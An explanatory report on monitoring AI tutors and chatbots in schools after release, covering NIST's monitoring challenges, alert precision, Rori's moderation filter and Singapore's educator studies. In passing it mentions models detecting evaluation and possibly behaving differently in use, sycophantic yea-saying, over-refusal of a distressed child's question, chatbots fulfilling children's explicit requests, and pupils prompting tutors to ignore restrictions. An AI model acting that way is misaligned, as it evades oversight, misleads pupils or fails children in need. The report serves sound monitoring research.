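# Monitoring AI in classrooms after release, and which signals reveal harm early

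## Who watches a classroom AI after release, and what counts as a signal

Monitoring an AI system after release means measuring what it does once real people use it, rather than what it did in earlier tests. In schools, these systems are mostly chatbots, which use a large language model to answer typed text with text. Some are general products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Others are AI tutors, which converse with pupils to help them learn; Khanmigo is a well-known American example. Both kinds have faults that often appear only once pupils use them.

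These tools are already routine, at least in the United States. Seven in ten Americans aged 13 to 17 use AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which draws on a spring survey of 1,017 teenagers. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), conducted in the same weeks, found that 62% of teachers have used AI for some part of their work. Teachers' use has held steady over the past year, Langreo (2026) reports in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*.

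Much of pupils' AI use seems to happen outside anything the school provides. Only 21% of the teachers in the Ipsos poll said that their school supplies AI software for students. Of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general chatbots and 14% use tutors. Common Sense Media found that 44% of these teenagers had run into a block on a school network or device, and that 59% of those who did had switched to their own phone or laptop. This means about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork have gone around a school's block by using a device the school can't monitor. So even perfect monitoring of a school's own AI tutor would cover only part of what its pupils do with AI, and possibly the smaller part.

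### The chain from developer to pupil

Three organisations are usually involved in bringing a language model to pupils. The developer builds the model. The supplier, which is sometimes also the developer, builds a product for schools on that model. The deployer is the school, district or ministry that puts the product into use with pupils.

Deployers differ greatly in what they can demand from AI companies. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes two examples. In South Carolina, which has no state guidance on AI in schools, the 50,000-student Charleston County district wrote its own policy and learned from focus groups that pupils were using AI everywhere and without guidance. In Utah, a state official negotiates privacy agreements and prices with AI companies on behalf of districts. Agreements like Utah's would be the natural place for a deployer to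 secure access to records, since a single rural school has little leverage over a software company.

Some products have no deployer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 as a consumer product, and the closest equivalent to a responsible institution is a parent who has linked their account to the child's.

To see which records each party holds, suppose a fourteen-year-old is using an AI maths tutor at nine in the evening and types that she can't do any of this and doesn't see the point of herself. The supplier's software adds its own instructions to the message (explain the method, don't give the answer) and sends everything to the developer's model. The developer's log now contains the text, the reply, the time and the supplier's account number. It ordinarily doesn't include the student's school or age unless the supplier chooses to send them. But the developer handles traffic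 from many products, so it can notice that a new version of the model flatters people more than the old one did.

The supplier keeps the transcript and can link the message to an account and to that pupil's earlier sessions. It can often also link it to scores from a moderation classifier, a model that scores messages for categories such as sexual content, harassment or self-harm. The deployer typically gets a dashboard showing minutes of use, topics covered and perhaps a list of flagged conversations. Whether it can open the transcripts depends on the product and the contract. The teacher sees the girl the next morning. The girl may have her head on the desk, or she may hand in flawless homework and then fail to start the same problem on the board. Test results reach the school weeks or months later. The supplier may never learn of them, and the developer almost certainly won't.

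No single party in this chain has the transcript, knows who the child is and sees what happened in the classroom as a result. Monitoring of deployed AI has this problem in general, and the most thorough survey of it comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025 with staff of more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It quotes Bommasani and colleagues' finding that a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a company further down the chain monitors that use and reports back. Workshop participants asked what information should pass up and down the chain, and in which circumstances, but none had a settled answer.

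Companies have both respectable and bad reasons for not reporting incidents. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its customers privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of activity may be enough to identify someone, even in a report without names. If a report described a fourteen-year-old in a small school at nine o'clock on a Tuesday, a classmate could easily work out who the student was. The bad reasons are commercial. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

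Teachers are best placed to see the consequences of classroom AI, but most work without formal guidance on it. Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% of the 2,069 US public-school teachers surveyed in early 2026 had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools, while 34% had received no guidance of any kind. Guidance on what to watch for in pupils' use is presumably even rarer.

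### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers and suppliers test their products and catch many problems, but a language model can give different replies to the same message, so tests only sample its behaviour. Suppose a tutor gives a harmful reply to one in every 2,000 messages of a certain type. A tester who tries 500 such messages has a 78% chance of seeing no harmful replies. If each pupil in a district of Charleston's size then sends one such message a week, the tutor will give about 25 harmful replies a week.

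The product also changes after the test. A developer can replace the model under a tutor while the name, the logo and the school's contract stay the same, and participants in the NIST workshops listed the pace of vendors' releases among the main obstacles to monitoring. Even professional testers have trouble isolating the effect of a model change, and a school has far less chance of doing so. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment from Common Sense Media's testing arm, describes that product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features on top of ordinary ChatGPT. The testers ran the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all, but could not separate the effect of the new teen settings from that of any change OpenAI had made to the model in the meantime.

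A deployer could keep a baseline: a fixed set of questions, the answers from the first week of term, and a preset rule for how large a change calls for a review. Workshop participants asked for such baselines and "deviation thresholds", which suggests that few organisations have them.

Testers who play the part of a pupil tend to play one who wants to learn. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, Common Sense Media found that 25% take an answer and use it as it is, and 31% rewrite it to sound like themselves. Many also use AI in ways a teacher would welcome, with 43% using it to check finished work. An AI tutor can pass every test of how well it explains fractions and still do little for a pupil who only wants to get past the explanation. Rao and colleagues note that some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in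 ordinary use.

The remaining problem, and probably the hardest, is that some harms develop only after the AI has been tested. If a pupil stops attempting problems alone, homework marks may rise for weeks before an exam shows the damage. Detecting this requires tracking the same pupils over a long period, which takes extra logging and patience. NIST's participants named the overhead of such tracking as a barrier in itself.

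### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, which for a tutor would include marking algebra correctly after an update. Operational monitoring checks the infrastructure, such as whether the service stays up when a whole year group logs in at nine. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, such as when a pupil prompts a tutor to ignore its restrictions. Compliance monitoring compares the system with laws and standards, some of which, as in England, specify signals that a school product must detect. Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, such as a cohort that writes less well than the one before it.

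Software companies have long experience with uptime and security, but most of what can go wrong between a pupil and an AI tutor falls under human factors, where NIST found the widest range of unsolved problems. Practitioners at the workshops discussed human factors more than the published literature does, which NIST suggests may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants did not know how to monitor for flattery or for chatbots presenting themselves as human. They also knew little about who the users were, and one pointed out that the stakes are different when some users are children.

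Asking users is a poor way to detect harm because pop-up surveys tend to get no answer, or answers only from people who are unhappy. Surveys will probably work even less well with a thirteen-year-old who likes the chatbot because it does the homework.

NIST AI 800-4 catalogues what practitioners find difficult about monitoring AI. It doesn't measure how well any method works, its literature search stopped in June 2025, and it isn't about schools. It is useful to schools mainly because it shows how little they can borrow from other sectors. No sector has trusted standards for monitoring methods, so a supplier cannot meet a district's request for "industry-standard monitoring".

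### Signals, incidents and four harms

A signal is anything observable in use that changes the probability that harm is happening or about to happen. This deliberately broad definition includes a message about self-harm, a teacher's hunch, and a doubling in the length of a pupil's evening sessions, if such increases are more common among pupils who come to harm than among other pupils. An early signal is one that appears before the harm is serious or widespread enough to show in exam results, complaints or news. An alert is a message sent automatically to a responsible adult when a signal crosses a threshold. In a British school that adult is usually the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for acting on concerns about a child's safety.

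An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour harmed someone or nearly did. Near misses count because an AI tutor that gives dangerous advice to a sensible pupil may later give it to a desperate one. Other sources use the term more loosely. Rao and colleagues cite complaints that "AI incident" has no clear definition and that each public database of incidents applies its own criteria. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. News comes too late to be an early signal. Who must report an incident, and to whom, is a separate legal question.

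Four harms to pupils require different kinds of monitoring. Inappropriate content is sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable material in the model's reply, and a single message is enough to reveal it. Missed distress is a failure by both the product and adults to act on a sign of crisis in a pupil's message. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and the resulting conversations seem pleasant and helpful to anyone who doesn't know the right answer. Dependence develops over weeks, and the log may contain no objectionable messages.

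Dependence takes two forms, and each needs separate evidence. Cognitive offloading means letting the AI do the thinking that a task was meant to make the pupil do. Emotional dependence means relying on the AI for comfort or company in a way that displaces people. Learning analytics, the measurement and analysis of data from pupils' use of learning software, can detect signs of cognitive offloading, such as a pupil asking for the answer before trying a single step. Emotional dependence is harder to detect because the logs show how long a pupil spends with the chatbot but not whether the pupil is seeing less of friends.

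A moderation classifier scores messages one at a time, so it works best for detecting inappropriate content. It can also catch distress when a pupil expresses it explicitly. It is nearly useless for detecting sycophancy and dependence because its categories don't cover them.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall and precision measure how well an alert system works. Recall is the share of real cases that produce an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases. Suppliers tend to quote figures that sound like recall, but precision determines how many of the alerts a safeguarding lead has to check are false. When real cases are rare, a system can have high recall and very low precision.

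If 10 of 1,000 pupils are in real distress, a detector with 90% recall finds 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also raises an alert for 5% of the 990 pupils who are not in distress, which is about 50 pupils. The safeguarding lead receives 58 or 59 alerts, 9 of them real, so precision is about 15%. About seventeen in twenty alerts are false, rather than the one in twenty that a 5% false-alarm rate might suggest.

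In general, if $p$ is the share of pupils in distress (the base rate), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If distress were ten times rarer, affecting one pupil in 1,000, the same detector would produce about the same number of false alerts, because nearly all the pupils were fine to begin with. The expected number of true alerts would drop from 9 to 0.9. Precision would fall to under 2%, or about one real case in every 57 alerts.

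| Pupils in distress per 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, as the third row shows, while a lower false-alarm rate improves it a great deal. But the usual way to lower false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, which means more real cases are missed.

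False alerts outnumber true ones by even more if the detector judges messages instead of pupils. If each of the 1,000 pupils sends 20 messages in a week, and each of the 10 in distress reveals it in just one, the detector must find 10 messages among 20,000. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier says whether it is a percentage of messages or of pupils.

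An alert with low precision can still be useful. In the original example, an alert raises the probability that a given pupil is in distress from 1% to 15%, which is a strong signal. Whether that is high enough depends on the response, since 15% is ample reason for a quiet word after class but far too low for a police visit. It also depends on staff time, because 58 alerts at 15 minutes each take 14.5 hours.

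A school can measure a detector's precision by following up each alert and counting how many were real. It can't measure recall this way, because the pupils whom the detector missed produce no alert and often no record, so nobody knows how many there were. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that AI systems in general have the same problem, since in live use there is rarely a reliable set of right answers to check against. A supplier can therefore publish an honest precision figure after a term of follow-up without knowing the detector's recall. Outside testers write the distressed messages themselves, so they know how many alerts should arrive, but they measure recall only for messages that adults wrote.

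## Message filters and alerts in Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. It is supplied by Rising Academies, an education organisation founded in Sierra Leone, and most of its users are low-income middle-school pupils in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Rori's message filter is probably the best documented of any on a live AI tutor. Levonian and Henkel (2024) published its design, with counts from eleven weeks of public use, in *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*. Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) described it at greater length and discussed its limitations more frankly in *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*.

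The study used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 23 October 2026 as the model's shutdown date, and OpenAI removed the moderation classifiers from that period a year earlier. Rori now runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude*. The error rates below therefore describe a system that no longer exists, but a supplier could use the same monitoring design with any model. The study is also partly a supplier's account of its own filter, since Anthropic's case study identifies Henkel as a product manager at Rising Academies.

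The filter covered a short chat that taught new users "growth mindset", the idea that ability grows with practice, before they started practising maths. GPT-3.5 led each pupil through fixed phases, ended every message with a question and stopped after about ten turns. Pupils have few chances to go off topic in a chat this structured, so it is about the easiest kind to keep safe.

### From message to alert

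When a pupil sends a message, the software first checks it against a list of unambiguous curse words. A word list is crude, but Levonian and Henkel kept it because parents and educators can understand it more easily than a statistical model. The message then goes to OpenAI's moderation classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of eleven categories and subcategories. If a score exceeds the threshold for its category, the filter flags the message. GPT-3.5's replies go through the same filter.

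To set the thresholds, the team asked 17 Rising Academies educators and system designers to attack the chat with off-topic, disruptive, abusive or graphic messages. Over 57 conversations they identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged, an average of fewer than four per category, and the team adjusted the thresholds accordingly. People trying to break a chatbot write few innocent messages, so the exercise could show that a threshold was too high but was much less likely to show that one was too low.

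Flagged messages count as high risk if they involve self-harm, sexual content involving minors, or threats, and as low risk otherwise. When a message is low risk, the software removes it from the text sent to GPT-3.5 and asks the pupil to continue with something more appropriate. A high-risk message ends the conversation and triggers an email alert to an internal team. The software tells the pupil that "a real person needs to look at this" and that Rori will not reply until someone has done so. The team also has dashboards of the most recent and the riskiest conversations, and a protocol for reporting disclosures of, for example, sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts.

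In the public deployment, people used Rori outside school, so it had no deployer. The alerts went to the supplier's staff, who had never met the child and might be in another country. Levonian and Henkel defend handing serious messages to a human, but they concede that ending the chat is not ideal. They suggest opening a support session with a person inside WhatsApp, or connecting the pupil to a contact at school. They don't report how long a person took to read an alert. This delay matters a great deal when the software has just stopped answering a child in trouble.

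### What a moderation score measures

A moderation classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built early versions of its classifier. A neural network turns text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score for each category. Finding enough examples of the rare categories is the hard part. Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled included self-harm, so a thousand prompts chosen at random would probably contain no examples of it.

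The team used the current classifier to help choose what people should label next. It combined three samples of real traffic: messages chosen at random, messages with high scores, and messages with scores near 0.5, where classification was least certain. This found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling did. Where real examples were still lacking, the team trained the classifier on examples written by GPT-3. In one template, the team asked for a forum post by a young teenager about a friend's self-harm, without the phrase "self-harm".

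The score depends on how the category is defined, and the definitions cover fewer messages than would worry a teacher. In the 2022 scheme, self-harm content had to contain a graphic description or show support for self-harm. OpenAI later added a category for people who express an intention to harm themselves. A pupil who writes that she doesn't see the point of herself hasn't described an act or expressed an intention, so her message may well score low. Some risks that matter in a classroom have no category.

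Classifiers also detect some categories more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for the successor to the classifier that Rori used, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and a perfect score is 1. Sexual content scores 0.950. The three lowest scores are for threatening harassment (0.637), instructions for self-harm (0.673) and threatening hate (0.711), all of which belong to Rori's high-risk group. If the older classifier had the same pattern, Rori was relying on the classifier's least reliable scores when it took its most drastic action.

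### Eleven weeks of public use

Between 13 February and 1 May 2024, 8,168 students held 8,755 conversations with Rori, totalling 126,278 messages, of which students wrote 54,384. The filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000 student messages, or about 40, across 27 conversations. Levonian and Henkel read all 27 conversations and judged that every flagged message deserved some correction.

| Category | Risk level | Student messages scoring 0.1 or more | Scoring 0.5 or more |
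|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Low | 141 | 36 |
| Sexual content | Low | 28 | 5 |
| Hate | Low | 3 | 1 |
| Violence | Low | 2 | 1 |
| Self-harm | High | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | High | 1 | 1 |
| Threatening harassment | High | 1 | 0 |

A message can count in more than one row, and no message reached 0.1 in any of the other four categories.

The filter raised one high-risk flag in the whole period, and it was false. The student had used violent language that called for a correction but gave no sign of self-harm. Under Rori's rules, a false flag of this kind cuts a child off from the tutor until someone reviews the case. But one false alarm in 54,384 messages is a rate of about 0.002%, far below the 1% and 5% in the earlier worked examples, and a small team could easily check it.

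The filter's recall for serious messages is unknown, because the team found no serious messages and, by the time of the 2025 article, had never needed to use its reporting protocol. If Rori's pupils had mentioned self-harm as often as the users in OpenAI's 2022 sample, there would have been about 22 such messages, but the classifier gave at most two messages a self-harm score of 0.1 or more. The most likely explanation is that a ten-turn chat about practice and mindset rarely brings up self-harm, whereas OpenAI's users wrote about anything. But the classifier may also have worked less well on Rori's messages. Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where the texts were much longer. A WhatsApp message from a twelve-year-old in Freetown differs from OpenAI's traffic at least as much as those datasets did.

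Overall accuracy would be a useless measure of this filter. Only 0.31% of student messages scored 0.1 or more in any category, so a filter that never flagged anything would probably have been right more than 99% of the time. Markov and colleagues faced the same problem when they audited their human labellers, so they checked each category's labels on samples rich in likely violations.

### Replies that are harmful only in context

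Levonian and Henkel also found 48 conversations in which at least one message scored 0.1 or higher but none reached the filter's thresholds. In 40 of these, a student had written something that called for caution or correction. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately in 37 of the 40, and in the other 3 it ignored the remark or equivocated.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a chatbot can cause harm. It can produce harmful content itself (the instigator effect), give unsafe advice in a dangerous situation (the impostor effect), or agree with something harmful or fail to object to it (the yea-sayer effect). The paper's example of a yea-saying reply is "I agree with you!", which is harmless after a remark about practising fractions but harmful after a remark that girls can't do maths. A filter that scores only the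 reply gives it the same score in both cases.

Rori's figures show that an output filter is poorly suited to this problem. No GPT-3.5 message in the deployment scored above 0.044, so catching the three failed replies would have required a threshold below that, and possibly far below. About 1% of GPT-3.5's messages scored above 0.003. A threshold at that level would have flagged more than 500 messages and might still have missed some or all of the three.

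The researchers found the failures by searching on the student's score and then reading the reply. A supplier could do this routinely with little work, since 48 conversations in eleven weeks is between four and five a week. It could also give a second language model both messages and ask whether the reply corrected the student. Levonian and Henkel recommend that designers monitor how common yea-saying is. This is sensible because 3 failures in 40 is 7.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. If a student politely gives a wrong answer and the tutor accepts it, both messages score near zero, so searching on the student's score misses the failure. This is sycophancy, and detecting it requires other measures.

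Levonian and Henkel also conclude that filtering students' messages eliminated instigator effects. Their evidence does not establish this, because they had no comparison group without the filter and GPT-3.5 may have written inoffensive messages in this chat anyway.

### What pupils' star ratings revealed

Before the public launch, the team tested the chat in six classrooms over three days in December 2023. The 109 students held 252 conversations, and the software asked them to rate each one from one to five stars when it ended. They gave five stars to 126 conversations and fewer than five to 16. Levonian and Henkel read the 16 and found no clear difference from the five-star conversations. One-word replies were a little more common in the 16 (75% of student messages, against 65%), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

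The published percentages make the ratings look slightly more favourable than they were. Levonian and Henkel report the 16 conversations as 6.3% of rated conversations, but 6.3% is their share of all 252 conversations, about half of which had no rating. Their share of rated conversations is between 11% and 13%. A more exact figure is impossible because the published counts add up to 267 conversations rather than 252.

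If the team had treated each low rating as an alert, it would have read 16 conversations and found nothing wrong. There may have been no harm to find, since the filter also flagged nothing in the classrooms, so this is only a partial test of ratings. But ratings would have weaknesses even in a larger test. The request for a rating came at the end of the chat, which four in ten classroom conversations never reached, so a pupil who left because something upset them probably never gave one. A pupil may also be happy with a tutor that let a nasty remark pass.

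### How much a clean sample proves

The team also checked for missed cases in the classroom test by reading 100 randomly chosen conversations. They found no harmful student messages that the filter should have flagged. This is reassuring, but a sample of that size could leave out rare misses.

Let $p$ be the share of conversations that contain a missed message. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen conversations contain no miss is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would produce so clean a sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of

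$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. With 100 clean conversations, the miss rate could still be about 3%: $0.97^{100}$ is 0.048, so a filter that misses something in 3% of conversations would pass this check about one time in twenty. (For the 252 classroom conversations themselves, the bound is tighter, because the team read a large part of them. At most five could have contained a miss.)

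A miss rate of 3% in the public deployment would mean about 260 conversations. But the bound doesn't apply there, because the 100 classroom conversations were clearly not equivalent to a random sample of the public ones. The classroom students were in a supervised study hall, while the later users were on their own phones. The highest score for a student's message was 0.045 in class and 0.989 in public use. Students finished about 60% of the conversations in class and 39% outside it. The team also adjusted the prompts and lengthened the chat between the classroom and public use.

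The bound also depends on the conversations being independent, but all 252 came from 109 pupils in six rooms, and classmates copy one another. If the 100 conversations carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the bound would double to 6%. The reader must also recognise every miss, including messages in local slang and serious messages phrased as jokes.

In the public data, the filter failed to flag at least 40 conversations in which a student needed correcting, or 0.46% of the total. To put an upper bound on the misses, the team would have to read a random sample of public conversations. If a sample of 300 contained no misses, the bound would be 1%, and reading them would take ten hours at two minutes each. A dashboard of the riskiest conversations is useful for finding bad cases, but it can't replace this sample because conversations that the classifier wrongly scores near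 zero never appear on it.

### Choosing a threshold

A rough calculation from the same counts suggests that the filter's thresholds were too high. As deployed, the filter flagged 27 conversations, all correctly, so its precision was 100%. But it missed 40 others that it should have flagged, so its recall was at most 40% (27 of 67). If the team had lowered every threshold to 0.1, the filter would have flagged 75 conversations, 67 of them correctly. Precision would have fallen to 89%, but the filter would have caught every case the researchers know about.

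That conclusion needs some care, because GPT-3.5 handled 37 of the 40 unflagged cases well by itself, and a reply that addresses what the pupil wrote is probably better than a standard request to rephrase. Lower thresholds would have prevented three poor replies, but they would also have prevented 37 good ones and caused eight needless interruptions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the three poor replies were.

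Lowering the harassment threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 roughly quadruples the number of flags, from 36 to 141, but a threshold of 0.1 would have produced at most three flags in eleven weeks across all the high-risk categories combined. Reading three messages takes almost no time, while missing a child who is in danger could be catastrophic, so the threshold for telling a human should be very low. A low threshold causes problems in Rori because the same flag also ends the chat. A supplier could set one threshold for sending the email and a higher one for stopping the conversation. OpenAI gives software builders similar advice in its current guide, which is to treat scores as signals for a policy and not as automatic decisions to block.

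Any threshold is also tied to one version of the classifier. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and according to the guide, rules based on scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a newer classifier whose scores are meant to reflect how likely a message is to belong in a category. The old scores apparently didn't show how often a teacher would object, since five in six of the unflagged conversations with a score of 0.1 or more contained something that called for caution or correction. A threshold of 0.1 on the new scale may flag quite different messages. A supplier that keeps its test messages, including the harmless ones, can score them again after each upgrade and reset the thresholds before pupils are affected.

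## What teachers in Singapore flagged that standard filters miss

Rori's filter could find only what OpenAI's moderation classifier had categories for. In Singapore, a team working with the national learning platform instead showed educators real conversations and asked which ones needed a teacher to step in. Some of the educators' concerns fit no category in a standard filter.

### The Learning Assistant

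The platform, the Singapore Student Learning Space, has a chatbot called the Learning Assistant. The Ministry of Education built it and so is both supplier and deployer, although the underlying language models come from outside. Pupils can use it from Primary 4, when they are about ten. A teacher has to switch it on and can cap each pupil's interactions. According to the ministry's *What you need to know about preparing our students* (2026), the chatbot asks questions instead of giving direct answers, doesn't prolong conversations, and steers pupils back when they wander off task.

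*AI usage in schools* (2026), the ministry's reply to Parliament, describes how the education minister and some colleagues tried to draw the chatbot off topic by asking what was good in the canteen. It told them to get back on topic. This test was mild compared with the ruder things real pupils try.

Teachers can read every conversation. The ministry's teacher guide, *Set up Learning Assistant (LEA)*, explains how to open a page with all the pupils' responses and asks teachers to report unsafe replies to a helpdesk. For Primary 4 to 6, it recommends supervised use in class and closing the chat when the lesson ends. The procedure is entirely manual, so an adult sees a worrying message only if the teacher opens the page and reads that far.

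These limits probably prevent some harm, since a capped chat that closes with the lesson leaves little room for late-night dependence. But the safeguards "describe intentions rather than outcomes", as Daphne Anne Rodrigues wrote in a letter to The Straits Times, *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026). Someone has to read the logs to find out what pupils do within the limits.

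### Twelve educators and 120 conversations

*LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, a 2026 conference paper by Yeo, describes a project in which a team searched five weeks of Learning Assistant logs from real online or blended lessons for unsafe behaviour. The team combined what it found with published lists of risks to produce eight preliminary categories: toxic, hateful, violent and sexual content, self-harm, cyberbullying, cognitive shortcuts and age-inappropriate behaviour.

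The team then gave 120 conversations to 12 educators with expertise in teaching or pupils' wellbeing. For each conversation, the educators judged whether a teacher should intervene and tagged it with risk categories. Each educator then explained their reasoning in a one-hour interview.

The team chose conversations that were hard to judge. This was sensible, because the team would have learned little from twelve experts agreeing that a threat is serious, but it means the sample can't show how common any behaviour is. Yeo calls several behaviours frequent without giving counts, and doesn't report how often the educators agreed with one another. The agreement rate matters because if experienced teachers often disagree about the same chat, no detector can satisfy all of them, and its measured precision will depend on who follows up the alerts.

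Yeo lists five categories as additions to existing safety frameworks, although two of them, cognitive shortcuts and age-inappropriate behaviour, were already on the preliminary list.

Teachers flagged cognitive shortcuts because pupils often told the chatbot to do the task for them. A moderation classifier treats a request to write the end of a story as harmless, and the request would be normal from an adult at work. It's a problem here only because the exercise was meant to make the pupil think.

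Learning distraction covers pupils who sent meaningless messages, changed the subject or refused to do the task. Yeo attributes this to low motivation and worries that off-task pupils have more chances to misbehave in other ways. It may also signal a problem with the lesson. If half the class is off topic, the task is probably too hard or too dull.

In interviews, the educators said they wanted to know when a pupil described something stressful or hurtful that fell short of self-harm but still called for a teacher or counsellor. Classifiers built to detect descriptions of self-harm or a stated intention to self-harm miss this kind of distress.

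Emotional overreliance has the weakest support of the five. Yeo bases it on general concern about pupils turning to AI for comfort and describes no case from the logs. The ministry's guidelines say that chatbots should not be used for emotional support, according to its magazine article *Not all AI chatbots are the same*. Short classroom chats are unlikely to reveal pupils who ignore this advice, since they have commercial chatbots at home.

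Yeo doesn't define age-inappropriate behaviour, but earlier logs from Singapore give a good idea of what it covers.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Goh, Khoo and colleagues at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, recommend putting two risks in separate categories only when they call for different responses. By that test, distress clearly needs its own category, because it may require a counsellor that day. The classroom teacher handles both shortcuts and distraction, so they could probably share a weekly summary.

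There is direct evidence that general filters miss school-specific risks. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EduZone*, used one language model to write requests with a hidden bad purpose and counted how often other models complied. Adding ShieldGemma, a general safety classifier, cut compliance with biased or hateful requests from 28.1% to 2.1%. For academic misconduct it made no difference, and compliance stayed at 53.8%. When the researchers gave the same classifier a list of education-specific risks, that figure fell to 16.9%. (A filter that blocked everything would score 0%, so these numbers alone don't establish that the improved filter is usable.)

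### What pupils asked when they worked alone

For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), also from GovTech, interviewed two primary-school teachers who had tried a chatbot in science lessons. They also read 282 prompts logged during a lesson by one of these teachers, and 26,525 logged from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used.

The pupils asked the chatbot many sexual questions, from questions about kissing to requests for explicit material, and it fulfilled some of the explicit requests. A child is more likely to ask what a sexual term means than to use it. The pupils also asked about violence and other crimes, swore at the chatbot and tried out racist slurs. One teacher thought pupils felt safe asking a chatbot things they would never ask an adult. Much of what the pupils wrote would be unremarkable from an adult, so a filter designed for adults lets it through.

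The same teacher said that inappropriate queries were "far more frequent when students worked on their own". In groups, classmates told the teacher when someone tried to generate something unsuitable. This is one teacher's impression, without counts, and part of the difference may be that four pupils sharing a device type fewer messages than four pupils with a device each. But it's plausible, and it's a reason for teachers with little time to start with the chats that pupils had alone.

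Both teachers thought it was impossible to read every pupil's history. At ten seconds a prompt, the 282 prompts from one lesson would take 47 minutes to read, which may be longer than the lesson. The larger set would take 74 hours.

Khoo and colleagues turned their findings into a test of 299 prompts. Their scores for six models are now out of date, but one comparison still shows how much the supplier's instructions can change a model's behaviour. GPT-4o mini refused 4.3% of the prompts when its instructions said only that it was a teaching assistant for children. The same model refused 97.0% when they said that it was helping 12-year-olds with maths, should guide them step by step, and should not answer anything irrelevant.

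However, a high refusal rate isn't always good for the child. One pupil in the logs asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A chatbot that ignores everything irrelevant to maths would ignore this too, and the test would count that as a success. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) found this failure in newer models. They wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, without revealing that a child was asking. In the self-harm category, 83.8% of the replies were refusals without adequate guidance.

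The researchers also could not find out who had asked the question, because the logs contained no pupil IDs. Anonymised logs are useful for designing a detector, but not for helping the child who wrote a particular message.

### Insults aimed at the chatbot

Yeo found "prolific displays of demeaning and intimidating language" towards the Learning Assistant. An ordinary harassment filter would catch some of this, and harassment was the most common category in Rori's public chats. But there is no victim, so it isn't obvious how a teacher should respond.

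Yeo suggests that pupils may be experimenting because the chat seems private and a chatbot can't retaliate, but says the study can't determine the cause. Some pupils may be acting out a deeper unhappiness. If abuse is as common as the paper implies, it must be a weak signal by itself, because most pupils who insult a chatbot will have nothing else wrong. Yeo therefore recommends extra support for pupils who insult the chatbot profusely and are also antisocial in class. An automatic alert for every insult would make the few useful cases hard to find. It seems more sensible to count each pupil's insults over several weeks, so that the teacher can compare the count with the pupil's behaviour in class.

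### Accuracy before speed

Yeo reports that the teachers interviewed also wanted an automatic system to put accuracy before speed, since false alarms would make them trust it less and missed cases would leave vulnerable pupils without support. For self-harm, however, they wanted an immediate alert.

In a Primary 4 class, the teacher closes the chat at the end of the lesson, so a detector that waits for the complete conversation delays an alert by less than an hour. That delay is harmless for most of the new categories. For example, a pupil who has been taking shortcuts can hear about it the next day. Waiting would be riskier with a tutor that pupils use at home all evening.

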